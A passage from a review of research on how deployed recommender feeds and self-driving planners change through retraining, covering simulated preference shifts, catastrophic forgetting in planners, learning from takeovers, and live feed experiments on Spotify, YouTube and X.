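One possible remedy is to model a user's original tastes and reward the feed for the clicks this model predicts, instead of the clicks she makes. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that people's interests also change for reasons unrelated to the feed. Someone who became interested in politics through a friend would keep getting a feed designed for her old interests. To avoid this, a designer would have to separate the changes the feed caused from those that would have happened anyway.

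### Estimating and penalising a shift

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, try to estimate how a new feed would change users' preferences before it goes live. They train a neural network on the lists that users saw and the items they chose. The network estimates a user's current tastes and uses them to predict her next choice. Engineers can check these predictions against the logged choices. To forecast the effect of a new feed, they let the feed propose a list, have the network predict the user's choice, add both to her history and repeat.

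A forecast that tastes will change does not show whether the change is bad, so the researchers use two baselines for comparison. One is the user's original tastes, and the other is the tastes she would have developed from random recommendations, which represent natural change. Their penalised feed scores each item by adding its value under her present tastes to its values under both baselines. Suppose one video is worth 0.9 under her present tastes but only 0.2 and 0.3 under the baselines, while another is worth 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6. An ordinary feed chooses the first video, but the penalised feed chooses the second because its total is 1.9 instead of 1.4.

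Carroll and colleagues tested this on artificial users who move towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. The test also made users' choices more predictable in two regions of taste, so that a feed could gain by moving people there. The scores below show how much the chosen items were worth under each set of tastes:

| Feed | Present tastes | Original tastes | Tastes after random recommendations |
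|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-term, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-term feed scored 31% higher than the short-term one on users' present tastes, but its items would have been worth almost nothing to them under their original tastes. The short-term feed shifted users' tastes in the same direction, but less. With the penalty, the long-term feed chose items that suited both original and present tastes, but its score on present tastes fell by 30%. The researchers describe this loss as slight. A company such as Kuaishou would be unlikely to agree, although nobody knows how large the loss would be in a real feed.

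These scores use the artificial users' true tastes, which a company could not know. When the researchers estimated the scores with their neural network, the penalised long-term feed still had a higher total than the unpenalised one. But the network overestimated the unpenalised feed's total, at 8.91 instead of 6.33. An engineer could have used these estimates to choose the safer feed, but would have underestimated the harm done by the other.

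Both baselines have weaknesses. If a feed must match a person's original tastes, it will discourage changes that she would welcome. A random feed also influences people, and in this test it slowly moved them in the opposite direction from the trained feeds.

### Language models as users

In newer simulations, a language model plays each user. It receives a description of a person and a record of what that person has seen, then chooses what to watch next. *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* (2025) identifies RecAgent, from 2023, as the earliest such framework for recommendation systems. RecAgent and a successor, Agent4Rec, both tried to simulate filter bubbles, in which people see an ever narrower range of content, but the paper considers these attempts limited in depth.

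*Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* uses artificial users to compare traditional recommendation engines with newer ones that generate the next item's code directly, as YouTube's system does. It measures the variety of content that users see and whether the model increasingly relies on a small set of codes. It also cites SimTok, a simulated short-video platform whose creators looked for demographic factors that make people's feeds more alike.

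A language model playing an artificial user can respond to what a video is about, so researchers do not have to write a formula for every reaction. But the rule for how tastes change is then inside the model, where it is harder to inspect. Earlier work found that these agents can produce realistic patterns of interaction. An agent that produces a realistic evening of viewing could still change its tastes too quickly or too slowly over a year. The model's training data probably also included many articles about filter bubbles, and its choices may reproduce what those articles describe.

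### How the results depend on the assumed rule

| Work | Assumed rule | Evidence for the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chaney and colleagues | Tastes stay fixed, but position affects choices | Click data support the position effect; fixed tastes are a simplification |
| Mansoury and colleagues | Users accept films according to rank alone | The starting ratings are real, but the acceptance rule comes from earlier modelling |
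| Krueger and colleagues | Seeing a topic always increases interest in it | Experiments found that repeated exposure makes news stories more believable, which is not the same as more interesting |
| Kasirzadeh and Evans | Posts from the opposing side strengthen a user's existing side | Some studies of social media found this, but the simulation greatly simplifies it |
| Carroll and colleagues | People move towards tastes that are easier to satisfy | An economic theory of how people choose their preferences |
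| Simulations with language models | The language model, its persona and its memory determine any change | Realistic interactions, but little evidence about long-term change |

Some of these rules contradict each other. Suppose a feed shows a right-wing article to a left-wing reader. Krueger and colleagues' rule increases her interest in right-wing articles, while Kasirzadeh and Evans's rule makes her more likely to click on left-wing ones. Strengthening her existing views would therefore require opposite strategies in the two simulations, and neither strategy would work if tastes were fixed.

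Real-world evidence does not show which rule is right. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) notes that modelling choices strongly affect simulation results, and that even large live experiments have reached opposite conclusions. The simulations therefore cannot predict whether a particular feed will make its users more extreme, more alike or just more interested in a topic such as football.

The finding about incentives depends less on the exact rule. Under three rules, training that rewarded or selected for later results produced systems that benefited from changing users. But the researchers built each simulated world so that changing users could bring a benefit. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that not every real feed will have this property. The incentive would be weak if tastes changed slowly, or if users left before the feed could benefit.

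Simulation also allows comparisons that would be unethical or impossible with real people. It would be hard to justify training a feed to polarise real voters to see whether it could. Krueger and colleagues could start both training methods with the same simulated readers, whereas two groups of real people always differ. Live experiments are also limited by short observation periods and platform restrictions, according to *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025).

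Researchers can learn more from a simulation by running the same feed under several rules. *T-RECS* (2021) describes a tool that reproduces the experiment by Chaney and colleagues with both single and repeated training, which makes it easier to change one assumption at a time. Krauth and colleagues would have reached a simpler and less accurate conclusion about homogenisation if they had tested their correction only on the MovieLens data.

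## What controlled tests of updated driving models show

Researchers can test the old and new versions of a driving model on the same traffic scenes and compare how they drive. Most of these tests focus on the planner, the part of the system that chooses the car's path for the next few seconds. They show whether training on new recordings improves a planner that already works, and whether it makes the planner lose earlier abilities.

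### Why new training overwrites old skills

Catastrophic forgetting comes from how training follows gradients. For each parameter, training calculates whether a small increase would raise or lower the error on the current examples, then moves the parameter in the direction that lowers it. Examples missing from the current data don't affect this calculation, even if the model relies on the same parameter to handle them.

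An invented planner with two weights, both set to 5, shows the problem. It calculates the car's speed in metres per second by adding the first weight if there is a car ahead and the second if that car is moving. Behind a moving car, it correctly drives at 10 metres per second. Behind a stopped car, it drives at 5 when it should stop. If engineers now train it only on stopped cars, the first weight falls to 0, but the second stays at 5 because it isn't used in those scenes. The planner then stops correctly, but it follows moving cars at 5 metres per second instead of 10. Weights of 0 and 10 would handle both scenes, but training only on stopped cars doesn't raise the second weight.

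Replay adds stored old scenes to the new data. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, express this as a formula for the training error, or loss:

total loss = average loss on new scenes + λ × average loss on stored old scenes

The number λ sets how much the old scenes count. If λ is 0.25, an increase of 1 in the old loss is worthwhile only if the new loss falls by more than 0.25. In the example, any λ above zero leads to weights of 0 and 10, because only those give the right speed in both scenes. But replay protects only the abilities that the stored scenes represent.

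A weight penalty requires no stored scenes and penalises parameters for moving away from their old values. In the example, if this penalty counts as much as the error, the first weight stops at 2.5. The planner then approaches stopped cars at 2.5 metres per second and follows moving ones at 7.5, so it has only half learned the new skill and has lost half of the old one.

Gradient projection removes the part of each update that would change the model's response to old scenes. The speed behind a moving car depends on the sum of the two weights, so training can lower the first only if it raises the second by the same amount. This also leads to weights of 0 and 10. But in a large network, preserving the responses to old scenes can rule out so many changes that the model can learn little.

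Adapters, such as low-rank adaptation (LoRA), are small modules added to a frozen model, so removing one restores the old model exactly. But while an adapter is active, it can affect every scene, because adding a trained correction of −5 to a frozen weight of 5 has the same effect as changing the weight to 0. The survey *Advancing autonomy through lifelong learning* describes other methods that enlarge the model when a task is too complicated for it.

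### A comparison with the model in service

Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested several of these remedies in *Continual Drive* by comparing each updated planner with the one it would replace. They used nuPlan, a public collection of real driving logs, and two planners, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner. Both planners receive the positions of other road users, a map and a route as data, so the tests do not involve cameras. The researchers trained the original PlanTF model themselves on 300,000 samples and started from the official published weights for Diffusion Planner.

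Each planner then trained on seven groups of scenes in turn, with 413,939 samples in total. The groups are named after scene types such as following another vehicle, waiting for a pedestrian and standing still in traffic, but in five of the seven, fewer than 5% of the training samples show the type named. In the "following" group, 92.8% of the samples have no vehicle to follow.

The researchers compared four ways of updating a planner. The first retrained all its parameters. The second trained only adapters (1.62% of PlanTF's parameters and 0.61% of Diffusion Planner's). The third combined adapters with replay, using 512 stored samples from each completed group, and the fourth combined them with gradient projection. Each method ran three times on each planner: once in the main order, once in that order with different random numbers, and once in reverse. There were 24 core runs in total.

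The researchers evaluated the planners in two ways. In open-loop evaluation, the planner proposes a path for a recorded scene, and the error is the average distance between that path and the one the human driver took. In closed-loop evaluation, the planner drives for 20 seconds in a simulation where its actions affect what happens next. The core closed-loop test had 64 scenes, eight from each group used in the updates and eight from a high-speed group that was not.

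The table gives closed-loop scores on the seven groups, on a scale from 0 to 1, with other road users repeating their recorded movements:

| Update method | PlanTF, main order | PlanTF, reverse order | Diffusion Planner, main order | Diffusion Planner, reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.528 | 0.528 | 0.823 | 0.823 |
| All parameters | 0.258 | 0.364 | 0.538 | 0.679 |
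| Adapters | 0.378 | 0.454 | 0.318 | 0.776 |
| Adapters with replay | 0.454 | 0.482 | 0.828 | 0.786 |
| Adapters with projection | 0.406 | 0.510 | 0.832 | 0.821 |

No method measurably improved on the original model. Li and colleagues calculated 96 uncertainty intervals for the difference between the final models and the original, using two measures of driving and two kinds of simulated traffic, and none lay entirely above zero. Only two scores in the table beat the original, both by less than 0.01.

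A test this small could reliably detect only changes of about 0.17 for PlanTF and 0.14 for Diffusion Planner, so it could miss a modest gain. The researchers therefore tested the eight main-order models again on 720 scenes, and all eight scored below the original. The closest were Diffusion Planner with replay, at 0.820, and with projection, at 0.829, compared with 0.851 for the original. The researchers give no margins of error for this larger test, so the smallest differences may be chance, but the results show no sign of a gain that the smaller test missed.

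Diffusion Planner started with a high score and had little room to improve. PlanTF started at 0.528 and had more room, but over its 12 runs, 146 results changed from pass to fail and only 56 from fail to pass.

### Closer to the recorded path, but worse at driving

PlanTF's open-loop error improved in 6 of its 12 runs, but its closed-loop scores fell in all 12. With replay in the main order, its average distance from the recorded path improved from 3.56 to 3.03 metres, while its driving score fell from 0.528 to 0.454. That drop in driving score is within the margin of uncertainty. The drop across all 12 runs is stronger evidence, although the runs are not independent because they share a starting model and test scenes.

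The two measures can disagree because average distance counts all errors of the same size equally. A path one metre behind the human driver's on an empty road has the same error as a path one metre to the left, in front of an oncoming lorry. Open-loop evaluation, like a silent test in a car, also never shows where the planner's own decisions would lead.

The order of training explains some of the misleading improvements. Four of the six came from reverse-order runs, which ended with a group already included in PlanTF's original training. The other two came from runs that used replay.

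Sometimes the open-loop result was too pessimistic. One adapter update moved PlanTF's paths in the other groups' scenes 1.56 metres further from the recorded paths. In closed loop, however, the updated model passed 13 of those scenes that the original had failed, and failed none that the original had passed. Open-loop error still identified the most badly damaged models, so Li and colleagues recommend using it to detect a collapse and using closed-loop results to judge whether an update is better.

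### The update that broke one planner

Diffusion Planner scored lowest, at 0.318, when it was trained with adapters but without replay or projection. This version still scored about 0.79 after six groups, and training on the seventh, named after stationary traffic, caused almost all of the fall. The original model passed 48 of 56 test scenes, while the final version passed 22. The final version's average open-loop error on the other six groups also rose by more than eight metres.

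Only 4% of this group's training samples carry the "stationary in traffic" label, so the group's name is weak evidence that the planner learned to stand still.

Replay and projection prevented the collapse when this group came last, removing 98.8% and 97.1% of the damage. They did not help when it came first, because both methods protect only groups learned earlier in the sequence and the researchers had stored nothing from the original model's training. All three adapter versions collapsed after that first update, but the next update largely repaired them, which is why the reverse-order scores in the table look fairly good.

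Li and colleagues also tried an order in which the stationary group came fourth. The planner without protection collapsed again, then recovered with the fifth group. Its final score was only 0.046 below that of the version with replay, compared with 0.510 in the main order. A company that tested only the last model would conclude that replay hardly mattered. But if it had released every version, its customers would have driven with the broken one until the next update.

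Training less than 1% of the parameters did not limit the harm. In open-loop tests, the stationary update damaged the other groups 1.75 to 2.02 times as much with adapters as with full retraining, depending on the run. LoRA ended at 0.527 in the main order without replay and 0.762 with it, both below the original model's score. Neither adapters nor LoRA is therefore a safeguard by itself.

The amount of data was not the whole cause either, because the stationary update still caused about half as much damage when every group had only 10,000 samples. The training recipe may be partly responsible. Diffusion Planner's published weights are running averages over many training steps, which smooth out sudden changes, and Li and colleagues did not use this averaging during the updates.

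### How much of the loss was forgetting

Across PlanTF's 12 runs, the final models' closed-loop scores averaged 0.135 below the original model's. A common measure of forgetting misses most of this loss because it compares the final model's score on each group with its score just after it learned that group. By then the planner was already 0.130 worse than the original on average, so the measure showed an average change of only −0.007.

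In the main order, 44% to 93% of this early loss came with the first update, depending on the method. That update used a group of scenes that PlanTF had trained on before the experiment. More training on these scenes made it drive worse, so new skills replacing old ones cannot fully explain the loss.

The averages also hid many changes in individual scenes. In PlanTF's 12 runs, 116 passes on earlier groups later became failures, and 117 failures became passes. Some of this is chance, because pairs of runs that differed only in their random numbers disagreed on 4 to 13 of the 56 scenes. Even so, an unchanged average does not mean a driver can rely on the car to handle a junction after an update as it did before.

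Li and colleagues then trained the planners on all seven groups at once instead of one after another. PlanTF with all its parameters updated scored 0.480, compared with 0.258 when it learned the groups in turn. Diffusion Planner with adapters scored 0.822, compared with 0.318. Learning the groups in turn had therefore caused much of the loss, but none of the jointly trained models scored higher than its original version, either.

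One likely reason is that the new data contained little about the planners' own mistakes. The seven groups consist of ordinary expert driving sorted by scene type, regardless of how well the planner already handled those scenes. A car maker that trains on takeovers would have more specific evidence of what needs to change.

The experiment differs from a car maker's updates in other ways. The researchers re-sorted existing logs to imitate a stream of new data. The stream had no real order in time, the logs did not come from a fleet, and no learning took place in a vehicle. The researchers trained the original PlanTF model for the experiment, so it had never been used in a real car. They kept the last version from each training run instead of the best one. Choosing the best would have helped little, since the largest gain at any point in the main-order runs was 0.032, well within the margin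 of uncertainty. The work is a preprint that tests two planners, so it cannot show how often commercial updates fail.

### Keeping the old policy available

Keeping both the old and new driving policies in the car prevents the new one from overwriting the old. *Confidence-aware reinforcement learning for self-driving cars* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2021) combines a rule-based policy with one trained by reinforcement learning. The learned policy takes control only when the rule-based policy seems to be performing poorly and confidence in the learned policy is high. *Continuous improvement of self-driving cars using dynamic confidence-aware reinforcement learning* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) applies this approach to a system that keeps learning from data it collects while driving.

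Suppose the default policy handles a certain junction well 90% of the time, and the learned policy has succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts. The learned policy's success rate is 95%, but with so few attempts, a standard 95% confidence interval extends down to about 76%, so a cautious system keeps the default. After 380 successes in 400 attempts, the rate is still 95%, but the interval extends down only to about 92%, and switching becomes reasonable.

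Cao, Jiang and colleagues report that their system matched or outperformed the default policy at every stage, in simulation and on an experimental vehicle. This comparison with the default policy tests the same question as the one by Li and colleagues. Cao, Jiang and colleagues also demonstrated their system at the 2022 Beijing Winter Olympics.

The promise that the system will do no worse than its default is modest, since a system that never switched would also meet it. The promise also depends on the confidence estimate. Four hundred good attempts at a junction are weaker evidence after its layout changes, and a dangerous situation that occurs once a year will not supply 400 attempts. The method is therefore better suited to common situations where the default is mediocre than to the rare ones that worry engineers most.

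### Learning from imperfect takeovers

In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained a driving model on real takeovers. Production vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai recorded the 30 seconds before and after each takeover, producing 11,162 usable recordings. About 36% involved navigation, 34% lane changes and 22% avoiding an obstacle. The cars used an end-to-end model with cameras and laser sensors. Ten times a second, the model proposes 32 paths for the next six seconds and chooses one.

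Drivers sometimes take over from the system unnecessarily, and sometimes too late. A model that copies a driver who brakes two seconds late learns to brake late.

To get better examples, the researchers created alternatives to each recorded path. They moved the driver's correction earlier by 0.5 to 2.5 seconds and made small random changes to the 32 paths that the model had proposed. They trained a second model to score all these paths, rewarding those close to good human driving and lowering the score of the recorded path when it led to a takeover within six seconds.

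The researchers changed the training target only in those six seconds, and only if an alternative scored clearly higher than the recording. They replaced about a third of the targets in that period. They then retrained the parts of the driving model that propose and choose paths, and left the rest unchanged. Replacing more than three-quarters of the targets gave a slightly lower success rate than this selective approach.

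The researchers tested three models in closed loop on 587 scenes reconstructed from takeovers they had kept out of training. The deployed model succeeded in 416 scenes (70.87%), a model that copied the drivers directly in 442 (75.30%), and the new model in 479 (81.60%). Direct copying helped at junctions but made the car slightly worse when other vehicles cut in front of it. The new method improved on the deployed model in all five categories of scene.

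This is good evidence that takeovers contain useful information, and the researchers used the right reference. But every test scene came from a takeover, which favours any replacement for the model that was driving. If two models each fail on a random 10% of scenes, the second will pass about 90% of the scenes where the first failed, even though neither is better overall. The bias is weaker here because the deployed model passed most of the scenes when it drove them in simulation. It also matters less for the comparison with direct copying, because both updated models started from the same model.

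The closed-loop test included no ordinary driving without takeovers, so it could not show whether the updated model had become worse at such driving. The other vehicles also followed their recorded paths regardless of what the car did.

### Asking for help before a mistake

*Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents SAGE, a method for detecting when a driving system needs help. A model predicts what will happen next and how likely a safety violation is. SAGE combines this risk with the model's uncertainty. If the result exceeds a threshold, an expert takes control, and the system learns from what the expert does. The expert can be a person, a set of rules or another trained policy.

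The threshold falls when recent predictions have been inaccurate. Suppose the predicted risk is 0.2, the uncertainty is 0.6, and the system averages them to get 0.4. It keeps driving on a familiar road where the threshold is 0.5, but hands control to the expert in an unfamiliar place where the threshold has dropped to 0.3. If the expert is a person, they must be ready to take over in the situations the system handles worst.

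Hu and colleagues tested SAGE on simulated routes, scenes based on Waymo driving logs, simulated hazards hidden from view, and a small physical robot. They report fewer safety violations and task performance comparable to that of strong baseline policies. SAGE starts from a competent policy, but matching strong baselines does not show that each update improved it. The robot trials are also only indirect evidence of how a car would perform at motorway speed.

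### Correcting mistakes in simulation

Gong and colleagues let a planner make mistakes in simulated nuPlan scenes. When the planner crashes or leaves the road, their software goes back through the preceding four seconds and searches a library of 4,096 paths for one that would have been safe from each position. It discards moments when no path would have been safe. The software also collects near misses and moments when the planner drove very differently from the human driver. The planner trains on these corrections together with stored ones from earlier rounds, then drives the scenes again.

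On 272 difficult scenes, the original planner scored 60.67 out of 100, and after five rounds of updates it scored 83.51. In the first round, its score for avoiding collisions rose from 75.55 to 91.36, but its score for making progress fell from 94.81 to 74.68, so the planner had become much more cautious. Its progress score recovered to 91.80 by the fifth round.

The researchers tested the planner on the same 272 scenes for which it had trained on corrections, so the gain is limited evidence about how it would do on other roads. Training on recordings of the human drivers' paths raised the score only to 60.79, so memorising those paths alone cannot explain the gain. The planner also improved from 65.25 to 78.38 when the other vehicles reacted to it, which they had not done during the updates, but the roads and starting positions were the same.

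The experiment also suggests that retaining old knowledge helps. A planner trained only on each round's new corrections reached 79.51 in the fourth round but fell to 76.17 in the fifth. The full method, which combined replay with two other ways of preserving earlier behaviour, kept improving.

### Why the verdicts differ

| Study | New training examples | Reference | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
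| Li and colleagues | Ordinary expert driving | Original planner | Scenes from separate logs | No measurable gain in 24 runs |
| Cao, Jiang and colleagues | Data collected while driving | Default policy | Simulation and an experimental vehicle | Equal or better at every stage |
| Ren and colleagues | Takeovers and altered versions of them | Deployed model | Other takeover scenes | Success rose from 70.87% to 81.60% |
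| Hu and colleagues | Expert control in risky moments | Strong baseline policies | Simulation, logged scenes and a small robot | Fewer safety violations |
| Gong and colleagues | Corrections of the planner's mistakes | Original planner | The same scenes used for updates | Score rose from 60.67 to 83.51 |

These results come from overlapping research teams. Zirui Li of Nanyang Technological University is a co-author of the work by Li and colleagues, Ren and colleagues, and Gong and colleagues.

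The choice of training examples probably explains much of the difference. Gong and colleagues tested this with one planner on one set of scenes. Training on ordinary human recordings improved its score by 0.12 points, while training on one round of corrections improved it by 10.97. The small gain from human recordings resembles what Li and colleagues found with expert driving. A weak starting model alone does not explain the larger gain, because PlanTF also had plenty of room to improve and got worse.

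The studies also differed in their choice of test scenes. Ren and colleagues, like Gong and colleagues, looked for improvement in the scenes their updates were meant to fix, or in scenes of the same kind. Li and colleagues tested all seven groups after every run, including those learned long before, so their design was much more likely to reveal worse performance in other scenes.

The updates also differed in strength. Ren and colleagues made two passes through their data and kept most of the original targets. Li and colleagues made 20 passes through each group, with a peak learning rate ten times as high. The models are too different for an exact comparison, but the gentler training used by Ren and colleagues may have prevented some damage. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Gong and colleagues also made 20 passes in each round.

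A more decisive experiment would update one deployed model several times from takeovers and compare every version with the original on both new takeover scenes and ordinary driving.

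## What experiments on live feeds show

Engineers can run two versions of a driving model through the same reconstructed junction, but researchers can't observe the same person using two different feeds over the same month. To learn how a feed affects people, they therefore usually compare randomly assigned groups, as in an A/B test. The meaning of a difference between the groups depends on which feeds the researchers compared.

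### What a comparison has to separate

Suppose a viewer watches far more football after a year on a video app. The app chose videos to suit her, which a model that never changed could also have done. But the app also kept learning from her and other people, so her feed changed over the year. She might have watched more football anyway, because her team had a good season.

Comparing her habits in January and December mixes these causes. A control group accounts for the good season. But if the control group has a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from the accounts a person follows, the difference between the groups still combines the effect of personalisation with the effect of whatever the feed learned during the test. To isolate the effect of learning, researchers would have to start both groups on the same personalised feed and stop it from learning in one group.

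| Comparison | What a difference shows |
|---|---|
| The same people before and after | The feed's effect mixed with everything else that happened |
| A personalised feed and one that is not personalised | The effect of personalisation, including any learning during the test |
| Two different feeds, followed by the same feed for everyone | A change that lasts after the difference in feeds has ended |
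| The same personalised feed, with learning stopped for one group | The effect of continued learning |

### Google's test for lasting changes in users

Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* how Google measured whether people learn to ignore advertisements on its search pages. An ordinary A/B test is poorly suited to this because showing more advertisements immediately changes the number of clicks, and the size of that effect varies with the season and with other updates to the system. The gradual change in users is often much smaller than these variations, which the researchers found practically impossible to correct for with a statistical model.

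To measure how a test had changed users, researchers gave both groups the same treatment afterwards. Any difference that remains must come from what the groups experienced earlier. In an invented example, one group sees two advertisements per page for three months and another sees four. The four-advertisement group clicks on 3% of them and the other group on 5%, but this may only mean that the extra advertisements are less relevant. Both groups then see two per page. If the group that used to see four now clicks on 4.6%, compared with 5% for the other, the gap of 0.4 percentage points comes from a change in the people.

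This design gives no result until the test is over, so Hohnhold and colleagues added a way to track the change during the test. Each day they draw a new random group from a large pool that normally sees two advertisements, and show it four for that day only. On day 60, that day's group and the long-term group both see four, but only the long-term group has done so for two months. The difference between the groups shows how much users have learned so far.

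In ten such tests, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level along roughly exponential curves:

change after t days = final change × (1 − e^(−kt))

The number k sets the speed of the change, and the researchers could use the same value for all ten. If k were 0.02, a two-week test would show only 24% of the final change, and a 90-day test would show 83%.

The effects were strong on smartphones, and Google cut the number of advertisements on its mobile pages by about half over two years. The full paper, *Focus on the Long-Term*, finds that the quality of the advertisements people had seen or clicked determined whether they learned to ignore later ones. This is good evidence that a service can change its users' habits and that a company can measure the change, although it concerns advertisements rather than the choice of videos or posts.

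Long tests have problems of their own. Google identified users by cookies, small files that a website stores in a browser, so it could lose track of people who deleted them. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* discusses this and survivorship bias, which arises when a test measures only the people who stay. Suppose half of 100 viewers watch for 50 minutes a day and the other half for ten, an average of 30. If a worse feed drives away all the light viewers, the average rises to 50 minutes, although total viewing falls from 3,000 minutes to 2,500.

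Google's design would also be harder to apply to a feed that stores user histories, because the two groups' different histories would lead it to show them different items even after they returned to the same algorithm. The remaining gap between the groups might then come from those stored histories rather than from a change in the users. Researchers could distinguish the two causes by showing everyone the same list or by clearing the histories first.

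### Consumption and diversity

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports one of the largest randomised tests of personalisation. The test ran for two weeks in April and May 2019 and covered 852,937 paying Spotify users in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service before. Everyone saw a shelf of ten podcasts near the top of the home screen. For one group, a neural network chose the podcasts using each person's music history and demographic details. The other group saw the podcasts most popular with people of the same age group, gender and country.

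Personalisation increased podcast streams by 28.90%, or about two extra streams per 100 users. The extra streams came from people who would otherwise have played nothing, while those who would have listened anyway played slightly fewer podcasts.

Holtz and colleagues measured the variety of each person's listening with Shannon entropy, which is zero if all of it falls into one category and rises as it spreads more evenly over several. Someone who splits her time equally between comedy and news scores 0.69, and someone who spends nine-tenths of it on comedy and the rest on news scores 0.33. Among people who played at least one podcast, the average was 11.51% lower with personalisation. Personalisation also brought in new listeners, who may already have had narrower habits and so lowered the average. But the researchers estimated that the average score also fell, by 0.07, among people who would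 have listened either way.

Personalisation also made listeners less alike, even as it narrowed each person's listening. A measure of how far each person's mix of categories was from the average mix rose by 5.96%. The simulations of repeated retraining mostly predicted that people would become more alike.

The experiment does not contradict those simulations, because Spotify chose both sets of recommendations beforehand and did not update them. The shelf also disappeared as soon as a person played or followed a podcast. The trial therefore isolates the effect of personalisation from that of learning unusually well.

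Holtz and colleagues also found that variety was 3.31% lower among podcasts people reached from other parts of the app, compared with 17.70% lower on the home screen. They suggest that recommendations may affect what people look for on their own. A simpler explanation is that people who liked a recommended series went back to it through search or their library, which would not require their tastes to change.

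An earlier field experiment by Lee and Hosanagar found nearly the opposite pattern, with no loss of variety for individuals but less variety overall. Holtz and colleagues attribute the difference to different algorithms, settings and measures. The earlier work counted products instead of categories, which can change the result. If four people who each bought a different book all start buying the same two, each person buys more titles but the group buys fewer. If all the books are crime novels, a measure based on categories shows no change.

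One worry about political videos is that people's viewing becomes more extreme as well as narrower. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, using programs (bots) that operate YouTube accounts. Four bots first watched the same 60 videos as a real person, so YouTube had the same information about each. One bot then watched that person's next 60 videos. The other three followed simple rules. One picked the top recommendation beside the current video, one picked a random video from the same list, and one picked a random video from the home page.

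The researchers did this for 125 viewing histories, 93 of them from groups that watched far-right channels heavily. On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real person had, and the gap was largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. After adjusting for viewing history, the baseline gap was 0.016 for random recommendations beside the video, 0.029 for the top one and 0.047 for the home page. The partisanship scores had a standard deviation of 0.08. The gap did not grow as the bots watched more.

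This is strong evidence against the claim that YouTube's recommendations in early 2023 pushed people towards the extremes faster than their own choices did. It is weaker evidence about YouTube's earlier influence. The method treats the real person's videos as a measure of her own preferences, but earlier recommendations may have helped form those preferences. YouTube had also changed its algorithm in 2019 to reduce borderline content, so the results do not settle whether the older system radicalised people.

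### Satisfaction

A feed can hold people's attention with posts they would rather not see. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested this on Twitter, now X, with 806 US users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had chosen for each person, and the researchers retrieved the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from.

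Overall, people wanted to see the algorithm's tweets slightly more, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they wanted to see its political tweets less, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's internal tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the service. A company that judged its feed by time spent would have concluded that people preferred it, even though people said, when asked, that they did not prefer its political tweets.

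The algorithm also selected angrier tweets (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more partisan ones (by 0.24). If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.24 would make the average tweet it selected more partisan than about 59% of the tweets in the chronological feed. Readers felt angrier after reading the tweets it selected, but also a little happier.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets that each person most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility towards political opponents than the algorithm's feed, but the drop in hostility came almost entirely from removing attacks on the reader's own side. People also saw fewer tweets from their opponents. Asking users what they want could therefore make a feed both more pleasant and more one-sided. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of them selected for engagement,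 so a platform with more tweets to choose from might find civil posts from opponents that people would welcome.

### Political attitudes

Milli and colleagues also asked people how they felt about their political opponents after each tweet. The tweets the algorithm selected made people feel worse about those opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations. These were immediate reactions, which can fade before they affect a person's general views.

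Researchers working with Meta tested the longer-term effect during the 2020 US election by replacing the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw a substantially different mix of political content, but their political attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change. The researchers measured affective polarisation, hostility towards the other party relative to one's own, between two weeks and three months after the experiment began.

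*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 people. The researchers manipulated video recommendations to imitate filter bubbles, and also rabbit holes, in which each video leads to a more extreme one. They found limited effects on polarization. Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes on a site the researchers had built to resemble YouTube, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. Two of the researchers, Chaney and Stewart, had worked on the 2017 simulation of repeated retraining.

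Gauthier and colleagues obtained a different result on X. They paid 4,965 active US users to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and chance determined which. Before the test, 76% of them had used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. The experiment therefore switched the algorithm on for some people and off for others, and compared each with similar users who stayed where they were. The effects are in standard deviations:

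| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Every effect in the left-hand column except the last differs reliably from zero, while none in the right-hand column does. Of those who switched to the algorithmic feed, 40.9% had a negative view of Ukraine's president, compared with 33.4% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. These changes are modest, but they are large for seven weeks on a feed that people could have chosen in the app's settings.

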